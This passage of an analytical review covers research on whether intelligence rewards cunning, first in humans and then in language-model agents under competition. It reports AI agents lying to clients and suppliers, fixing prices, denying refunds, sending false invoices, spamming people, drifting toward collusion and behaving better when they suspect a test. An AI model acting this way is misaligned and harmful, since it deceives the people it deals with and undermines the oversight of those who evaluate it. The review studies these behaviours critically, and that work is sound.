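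Evidence on politicians is also mixed. The same society describes an earlier study of United States senators by ten Brinke's team. It found that senators who behaved in ways associated with psychopathy were less likely to win co-sponsors for their bills. The senators were already in office, so the study can't show whether such behaviour helped them get elected. A review of the dark triad and intelligence by O'Boyle and colleagues cites research that linked boldness, one component of psychopathy, to better performance by American presidents. Boldness can help without any deception, so a high psychopathy score is a poor guide to how much someone gained through cunning.

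### How much intelligence helps a career

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) studies who becomes a chief executive using records from the Swedish military, which tested nearly every man in the country at age 18. The data cover 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company between 2004 and 2010. The proxy for general intelligence is a test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability, which Adams and colleagues call noncognitive ability.

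The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Men in that top 17% were therefore about five times as likely as other men to run a large company. This is a substantial advantage, but fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5%. The interview rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive test did.

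Adams and colleagues then combined the two measures with height, which also predicts earnings and leadership. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% on this combined score. But of the male managers who scored higher than that, fewer than 1% ran a large company during the seven years studied.

The three traits explain even less about pay. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 0.1% of earners, but people with such traits would normally receive only about a tenth of the extra pay. Finance professionals earned more on average than doctors, lawyers or engineers, although their scores were not especially high. Chief executives with higher scores tended to run larger companies and earn more than other chief executives, but this relationship was weak too.

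How firms choose their leaders also matters. Chief executives of family firms had lower scores, especially those who belonged to the founding family but hadn't founded the company. Adams and colleagues suggest that these families choose from a small pool of relatives, who may make up for lower scores with connections and early experience of the business. Founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations below the heads of companies without family control, so founding a successful firm does not seem to require higher scores than rising to the top of an existing one.

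Luck probably explains some of what the tests do not, as it does among other top performers. Honesty and a taste for risk may also matter, but they were not among the three traits measured. The sample includes no women. It compares chief executives with nearly all the men who could have taken their place, which is a great strength because it avoids studying only those who had already succeeded.

### What clever people do when they can cheat

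Experiments can show how people treat a particular partner, which career studies rarely do. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play the game once with an anonymous partner and then take an intelligence test. Of those who scored at or below the median, 53% had cooperated, compared with 37% of those who scored above it.

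Kanazawa and Fontaine think more intelligent people are quicker to grasp that defecting is the better choice in this game, because their partner can neither identify them nor retaliate. Half the participants made their choice in front of a video of a man who appeared to be playing the same game. Although he couldn't see them, 56% of these participants cooperated, compared with 35% of those without the video. The video seemed to influence mainly the lower scorers, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

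The main result is not very secure either. It rests on a comparison of 20 cooperators out of 38 with 11 out of 30, and a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. An analysis that used exact test scores did find a statistically significant effect, but other experiments have produced conflicting results. Kanazawa and Fontaine cite one in which players moved in turn and more intelligent first movers cooperated more, though the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for attitudes to risk. In the same experiment, more intelligent second movers gave more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't, much as conditional cooperators would.

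In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied games that may continue after each round. They gave students a test of abstract reasoning and divided them into high-scoring and low-scoring groups without telling them why. The students then played several repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner from the same group. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points and mutual defection earned each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12.

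When each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, groups with high and low intelligence scores started with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then rose to 80–90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. When the chance of another round was 50%, cooperation was generally low in both, apart from one unusual session. The more intelligent players therefore cooperated more when the game was likely to last, rather than simply being kinder.

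Cooperation is more worthwhile in longer games. Suppose some partners always defect, while others cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for the rest of the game. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Cooperating throughout with the second kind of partner earns 192 points, 67 more than defecting from the start. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating in the first round loses only 13 points. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if more than 16% of partners are the cooperative kind. With a 50% chance of continuing, the gain from cooperating falls to 21 points, and the required share rises to 38%.

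The groups diverged because low scorers more often defected immediately after both players had cooperated. Defecting earned them 2 extra points in that round but put 23 points a round at risk if their partner retaliated. Proto and colleagues compare these defections to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. These small differences added up over many games. By the last five games, about 44% of players in the low-scoring groups always defected, although cooperative strategies would have earned them 28% more.

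Two further comparisons support this explanation. In the stag hunt, a game in which players gain nothing immediately by breaking off successful cooperation, intelligence did not significantly affect cooperation. When the researchers sorted people by agreeableness instead of test scores, the more agreeable groups cooperated about ten percentage points more in the first round, but most of that difference later disappeared. Intelligence, by contrast, helped people keep cooperating. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious.

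In mixed groups, high scorers cooperated more than low scorers and at first earned more, but the payoffs eventually converged. Proto and colleagues saw no sign that high scorers exploited the others. Low scorers benefited from mixing, since those who played only with each other earned about 3.5 points less per round than players in mixed groups. High scorers may have taught them to cooperate by consistently punishing defection. This is good for the group, but it reduces intelligence's advantage over rivals, because the rivals share the benefits.

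Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing players' intelligence test scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. They also tested a game in which both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome. When the difference between the players' payoffs was small, high scorers who knew the scores tried to force the outcome they preferred, which disrupted coordination. Knowing they were the cleverer player seems to have made them more willing to push for an unequal share.

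### Hidden cheats and weaker institutions

Researchers can easily miss the most successful cheats. A questionnaire about manipulation relies on people admitting to it, and O'Boyle and colleagues warn that respondents may give answers that make them look good. If clever manipulators do this more skilfully, the real correlation between intelligence and manipulation is higher than the measured one. Tests of psychopathy that count crimes may also miss offenders who avoid getting caught. This could help explain why the criminal side of psychopathy is associated with lower intelligence.

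Asking coworkers or watching interviews helps detect cunning only if the observers see through the deception. An employee who quietly takes credit for other people's work may get high ratings for competence, so some of the apparent advantage of competence in the study by Anderson and colleagues could come from cunning. Similarly, the most skilful deceivers among the hedge fund managers may have shown none of the behaviour the researchers were looking for.

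The career studies by Anderson and colleagues and by Adams and colleagues also come from the United States and Sweden, where courts, auditors and journalists expose at least some cheating. Cunning might do better in countries whose weaker institutions are less likely to catch cheats. Anderson and colleagues ask whether their result would hold in other cultures, or in organisations where relationships matter little.

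Their closest test compared organisations that employees described as more or less harsh, selfish and political. In the first study, disagreeableness was slightly more positively related to power in the harsher organisations. The estimated effect was 0.12 instead of 0.05 in organisations one standard deviation harsher than average, but the difference could easily be chance. The difference was even smaller in the second study. Harsh American companies still operate under American law, so we can learn little from this comparison about places where nobody enforces contracts.

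The short games in the experiment by Proto and colleagues may be a better guide to what happens when enforcement is weak, because a cheat is also less likely to suffer for it later in a game that will probably end soon. In those games, the high scorers generally cooperated about as little as everyone else.

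## What traits emerge when language-model agents are put under selection?

Researchers can rerun competitions among language-model agents under different rules, which they can't do with human careers. In some experiments, they replace unsuccessful agents with altered copies of successful ones, which is selection in the full sense. In others, they train a model on the messages an audience preferred, or let an agent rewrite its own instructions after a contest. No agent drops out in those cases, but competitive success still shapes what the agents do next.

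### Generosity over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a helping game like the one in Nowak and Sigmund's work on reputation. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in random pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could donate some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. Donors saw how much the recipient had given when it was last a donor. After the game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations and used the same model for all agents.

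Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those based on GPT-4o became less generous, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. But generosity rose sharply in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, first-generation donors gave away at least 50% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of early generosity. With only five runs, though, there is a one-in-ten chance that the three runs with the most generous first generations would also be the three where generosity rose sharply, even if the two were unrelated.

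It is also unclear whether selection caused these changes. Newcomers based on Claude were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while newcomers based on GPT-4o were often less generous. Much of the change may have come from the transmission term of the Price equation, because a model may shift strategies in the same direction whenever it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive. Testing this requires a comparison population in which survival is random.

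### A market that tells its agents nothing

Pilgrim and colleagues included such a comparison. Each population had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), without a calculator.

Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token of output, which is a short word or part of a word. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". In a third, neutral condition, there was no money.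 The program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

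The payment rules explain why the two markets diverged. With fines, an agent needs to be right 80% of the time to break even, so one with 37% accuracy loses an average of 215 a round. With charges for tokens, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens a round, regardless of accuracy. One that uses 309 tokens a round goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that guesses immediately can stay in business forever.

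The second market selected for short answers, and therefore also for wrong ones, although it did not reward errors themselves. The model multiplies large numbers more accurately when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from the markets. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", while a prompt from the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations".

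No agent had to scheme for this to happen. The agents never learned how the market paid them, whether their answers were right, or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory of earlier rounds and couldn't communicate, and the model that rewrote their prompts didn't know the rules either. The agents that took money for worthless answers misled nobody on purpose, much like the careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

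The neutral condition shows what rewriting does without selection. Accuracy rose there too, although the runs varied so much that this could be chance. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would explain part of the improvement in the market with fines. It probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy ended significantly higher in that market than in the neutral condition, even though bankruptcies led to fewer than half as many rewrites. In the market that charged for tokens, selection had to overcome any tendency to elaborate. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent at the end descended from the same original agent, which never happened in the neutral condition.

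All the agents used the same model and so had the same underlying ability, but selection changed how much of it they used. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, and no market both fined agents and charged them for tokens. In a market that did both at these prices, the average agent from the end of the first market would have lost 373 a round, and the average agent from the end of the second would have lost 510. Accuracy would therefore have been an advantage again, although both agents would eventually have gone bankrupt.

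### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Unlike those agents, the bidders in *Evolving Deception* knew they were competing. Ying and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior developer needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions.

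The client was another language model, GPT-4o, which saw only what the bidders claimed. A separate GPT-4o auditor compared those claims with each bidder's private profile and counted the false ones, without affecting who won. After a session, one bidder read the result and the client's feedback, considered what it could have done better, and rewrote its own instructions. Its opponent did not. These are the results for six models when the bidders had permission to misrepresent themselves:

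| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Sessions with a lie before | Sessions with a lie after | False claims per session before | False claims per session after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% | 56% | 94% | 98% | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 24% | 92% | 94% | 3.17 | 3.74 |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 30% | 94% | 96% | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 46% | 98% | 96% | 3.58 | 3.84 |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 42% | 90% | 90% | 3.42 | 3.84 |
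| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 46% | 94% | 98% | 3.40 | 3.72 |

When the instructions didn't mention deception, the results were similar. Qwen's wins rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of its sessions that included a lie rose from 88% to 94%.

Every model won much more often after one revision, but more frequent lying can't explain most of the gain. Qwen won more than four times as often while making slightly fewer false claims per session. We can't tell from a count of false claims whether the revised agents told more convincing lies or became better at presenting their real strengths.

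The bidders in these scenarios also couldn't get better at the work. A junior developer could change its pitch but not how fast it built a shop. The experiment therefore compares ways of selling a fixed ability and can't show whether an agent would gain more from lying or from improving its work.

After revision, the reasoning models GPT-5, Grok and Gemini, which work through a problem at length before answering, won 45% of their contracts on average, compared with 37% for the other three models. Ying and colleagues nevertheless argue that reasoning models waste effort on elaborate lies. They point out that after revision GPT-5 lied in 86% of its turns and won 46% of its contracts, while Qwen, which is not a reasoning model, lied in 82% and won 56%. They also cite the low win rates of some reasoning models before revision, but those models mostly lost to other reasoning models.

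Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. In those contests, the first bidder won 7% of the time on average and the second 3%, although the client was told to name a winner. The paper does not explain what happened in the other 90% of contests. If the client usually rejected both bids, the revised agents may have learned to satisfy the client more than to beat an opponent. The share of turns with a lie is also doubtful. With only one turn per session, it should equal the share of sessions with a lie, but for Qwen the two figures are 70% and 94%.

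### Guiding the bidders towards honesty or deception

Ying and colleagues then guided the revisions of Gemini, Qwen and Kimi in ten of the scenarios. One version of the guidance encouraged them to deceive and to put winning above ethics. Another told them to win by being the best option and not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Nothing actually carried over from one client to the next, so they had no reputation to lose.

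Both versions won often. Kimi won 90% of its contests with the deceptive guidance, and Gemini won all of its contests with the honest guidance. But the honesty-guided agents still lied in about 40% of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign that honesty requires more rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of false claims, so these agents apparently told more lies in fewer turns.

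The researchers also tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Unrevised agents won between 11% and 22% of these contests. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers more easily to new situations. This is plausible because a false promise to meet the deadline works in almost any scenario, whereas an honest pitch needs a real advantage. But the gap is three scenarios out of nine, which could easily be chance, and honesty-guided Qwen still won at least three times as often as unrevised agents.

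The agents' written reflections suggest that much of the lying was deliberate. Without guidance, Gemini chose deception in 80% of its reflections. When later asked to identify their own deception, agents given no guidance or told to be honest admitted all of it. With deceptive guidance, Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30% of theirs. In some reflections, agents justified lies as strategically necessary or as obedience to instructions.

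### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which would mean that once it is common, no rare alternative can spread. One could test this with a population of equally skilled deceivers. If the client always picks one of two bidders, each deceiver wins half its contests on average. A rare honest bidder would face almost only deceivers, so it would spread if it won more than half of those contests.

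The Bidding Arena, a simulation by Ying and colleagues, did not test selection, because it had no population in which one strategy could replace another and each agent revised its instructions only once. Deception did not emerge there, since every model already lied in at least 84% of sessions before revising its instructions, even without permission to lie. With honest guidance, Gemini won all its contests against unrevised opponents. If it had actually been honest, that record would have been evidence against the claim that selection favors deception.

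The client also had no way to learn from a bad choice. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with 96% of the client's decisions, so people might well have believed the same bidders. But a real client would find out after 14 days that the shop wasn't ready, and might trust the next bidder less. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers that usually succeed destroy the cooperation they depend on and then die out. One round of revision is too short to show whether something similar would happen here.

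*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) came closer to testing stability. Its agents, based on Kimi K2, wrote programs that played for them and could read the opponent's program. The researchers instructed one type of agent only to maximise its payoff, a second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive whenever it was useful. They measured how much each type earned against every other type, then calculated how a population would change if the types that earned more became more common.

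Which traits emerged depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceivers were both stable, so the outcome depended on which type was more common at the start. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain a point for each coin they collect, but lose two when the opponent takes a coin of their colour. In this game, plain payoff maximisers displaced both cooperative and deceptive agents, whatever the starting mixture. They were opportunists that exploited opponents and defended themselves as the situation required.

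These programs were easier to inspect than a bidder's private profile, which may have made deception harder. The calculation also used fixed payoffs, so the agents couldn't adapt as the population changed. Its results show that deception and honesty can both be stable in the same game, and that a general instruction to earn as much as possible can beat an instruction to deceive.

### Training on an audience's approval

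Competition can also change the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the more popular message and, in one version, also on the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

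A separate model then checked the messages for false or misleading claims. This table gives the results for the version that used the comments. A win rate above 50% means that the audience preferred the trained model to the original:

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
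| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 189% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media. The original rate was so low that more than 95% of its posts still passed the check after training. Two of their headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. For elections, for example, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

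The extra falsehoods explain little of the success in sales. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, they would explain only a small part of its 5.9-point advantage. Llama must have improved its pitches mainly in other ways, unless the misleading pitches it already made had become much more persuasive. Human readers also preferred its trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

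On social media, Llama and Qwen both became more popular, but Llama became more truthful and Qwen less truthful. Qwen's sales pitches also became slightly more misleading even though it hardly sold more, so the misleading claims may have been a by-product of training that brought no advantage. As in the market that charged for tokens, it is hard to predict which other traits will change when selection rewards one.

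### Learning the wrong lesson from success

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) left their models unchanged during the experiments but gave the agents a growing record of past choices and rewards. In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or more than about 42 points on an easy one.

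Agents that practised on easy problems had good reason to stop using the tool, but many also stopped using it on hard ones. After five rounds of practice, a model specially trained to use the tool did so on only 17% of hard problems, down from 57%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%. Without the special training, the same model's accuracy fell only from 55% to 50%. No agent in this experiment gained by deception. The agents generalised badly from their success on easy problems, and a more intelligent agent might have avoided this by noticing that the hard problems were different.

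A second experiment shows how an agent's success can spread through a group. In each round, eight agents decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had, so colluding increased an agent's capital on average only if the plan was more likely than not to succeed. All the agents saw the results before choosing again.

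When success required only two or four colluders, collusion increased over three rounds. When it required six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero. Training against collusion lowered the initial rate, but collusion could still spread. In one group of trained agents where four colluders were enough, five joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Unlike the deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model, these colluders did better as others joined them, which makes such behaviour hard to remove once it is common.

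### When lies reduce sales

Agents in the Bidding Arena had no reputations, but agents in some newer experiments do. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote product listings from real catalogues. Although the agents were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. The buyers, also language models, strongly preferred listings with invented features to honest ones.

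The marketplace could not check the products and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. Each round, it lowered a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ the rate it tolerates, r the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c the overall severity. With the researchers' setting of τ = 0.075, a seller with complaints from 5% of buyers loses nothing. They set λ to 3.6, so the same excess complaints reduce a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one near zero. The difference compensates for buyers who scrutinise trusted sellers less and therefore complain less about each lie. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that tolerated no complaints.

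Losing sales alone did not make the sellers more honest. They changed only if a note prompted them, after their reputation fell, to reconsider what might have caused the drop. The note didn't mention honesty. If it stayed in their memory, the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect. Explaining in advance that lies would reduce sales worked less well, leaving about half the added features false.

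A penalty therefore changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent connects the penalty with what it did. Selection works without that understanding, as the bankrupt calculators showed, but Yang and colleagues never removed a seller. In a market that removed sellers, the liars' lower sales might be enough to drive them out.

Better deceivers might still get around the rule. When the researchers told agents to keep their lying just below the level that would bring a penalty, the agents misjudged the limit. Between 47% and 77% of the features they added were false, and their reputations collapsed. A perfectly calculating seller could have stayed below the limit and kept a small advantage, so intelligence would have made this kind of cunning more profitable.

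Sellers can also exploit the time before a reputation forms. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested language-model sellers for signs that they intended to manipulate a reputation system, though they had not been told to. The detection rate was 43% for intent to exploit the first few rounds, when buyers had little feedback, and 16% for intent to exploit delays in updating reputations.

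Other rules can make selection favour cooperation directly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. In single games without extra rules, the models consistently defected. It then added repeated play, visible histories, a mediator that could choose on the players' behalf, or binding contracts.

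Contracts and mediators worked best, while cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. If both sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does.

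Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if models with higher payoffs became more common. Under the added rules, this selection increased cooperation significantly, because models that cooperated well now earned more.

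## When AI models compete directly, does the more capable one win, and how?

The bidders that rewrote their instructions changed as they competed. In other contests the models stay fixed, so it is easier to tell whether the most capable one wins and how.

### Test scores and profits

The company Andon Labs has tested dozens of models on running a simulated vending machine for a year. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500, looks for wholesalers, haggles with them by email and sets its own prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts.

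A common proxy for general capability is the Intelligence Index, which combines results from several sets of difficult tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points more than either of two OpenAI models. It earned far less than both with the vending machine, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

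| Model | Intelligence Index | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | $5,422 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | $15,515 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | $9,619 |

Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, did better but shows the same mismatch. It led the index in November, although it took an average of 45 minutes per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). On Vending-Bench it came only twelfth, with $9,628, according to a Chinese news report (新智元, 2026, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*). Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484.

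Fable 5.2 seems to have lost money through caution. It recognised the test, recalled the paper about it, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and haggled weakly, so it paid 40% more for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to risk aversion. The model also had trouble remembering what it had done.

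Over a wider range of ability, more advanced models clearly earn more. Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35, Grok 4.5 with $3,887 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Version number is only a rough measure of ability, though, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs' trend line through the record holders rises by $822 a month, but it has to rise because each record is higher than the last. The index may predict little among the leading models because they are all very able, much as grades predicted little about power among graduates of selective universities.

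According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by switching suppliers. Both habits are better play, although a model can lie while bargaining.

A final balance also leaves out the fees for running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol's final balance averaged $14,428, which was $1,087 less than Astra's, and subtracting the fees cuts Astra's lead to $381.

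### Machines at the same location

In the multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, each model runs its own vending machine at the same location. The models can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score. Results from playing alone indicate ability at this task better than the Intelligence Index does, but even they do not always predict the winner.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena, although Opus 4.7 averages more when each model runs alone ($10,937 versus $7,524). *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, who is not a neutral observer, said GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. In partial support of this account, Andon Labs found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were accurate.

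The next table compares two later rounds. The July Arena balances come from TechFeed, a Japanese news site, and are approximate.

| Round | Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $7,400 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $7,000 |
| July | Kimi K3 | — | $3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
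| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

In July, the better solo player lost by an average of only about $400 over six games. Opus 5's solo balance has an error range of more than $2,000 either way, so luck could easily have decided the order. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. If the three models had been equally good, one of them would still have won at least three games a third of the time. The evidence that GPT-6 Sol is the best shopkeeper of the three is stronger than those wins alone, because it also earned much more than the other two when playing alone, over six runs each.

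### How much did lying help?

Both winners in the table behaved dishonestly, and so did the models they beat.

In July, all the models were buying drinks for $1.50 each. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Its profit on each drink fell from 65 cents to 64, so it needed to sell only 1.6% more drinks to increase its total profit.

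Opus 5 cheated more often than its rivals but finished second to GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Ignoring refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a game compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance.

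Lies to suppliers may have been worth more. In September, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00 without success. It then told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By this standard, all three September models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

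None of the three models agreed with the others to fix prices. Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and decided against it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games.

Comparing different models can't show how much money lying earned, because the models also differ in skill. The best evidence that lying pays comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 gave up the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models, though it still joined some cartels, and it earned less than they had. But GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it had the highest balance of any model when it came out. A proper test would run the same model with and without permission to lie and compare the balances.

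Scheming can achieve very little, as Claude Fable 5 showed in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices, but it finished last. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude, and a seller outside a cartel can easily undercut its members.

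In other simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had more success at exploiting its rivals. Futurism reports that it got them to raise the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent them to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a high markup when they ran short. These tricks worked because its rivals trusted its advice or had nowhere else to buy.

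### A contest without inspectors

The Arena's conditions favour cheating. Models could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply, that management "may or may not" act on it, and nobody ever did. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. A real shop would risk bad reviews, complaints to the card company and perhaps a lawsuit.

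The instructions push in the same direction. According to *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's safety tests, the Arena prompt given to Claude Mythos Preview threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. A model that lies under these instructions may be playing the game as it understands it. Fable 5, for instance, called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation.

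Models that recognise a test may also behave better than usual. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a single line telling Fable 5.2 that the environment measured its behaviour cut its cheating rate on one task from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, it makes contests harder to interpret, since a model might behave honestly because it suspects a test, or cheat because it believes nobody real gets hurt.

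### Contests with real money

Deception has so far earned the models almost nothing from real customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them so heavily that one complained publicly. Total revenue was zero. The researchers cancelled the invoices at once, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have paid them.

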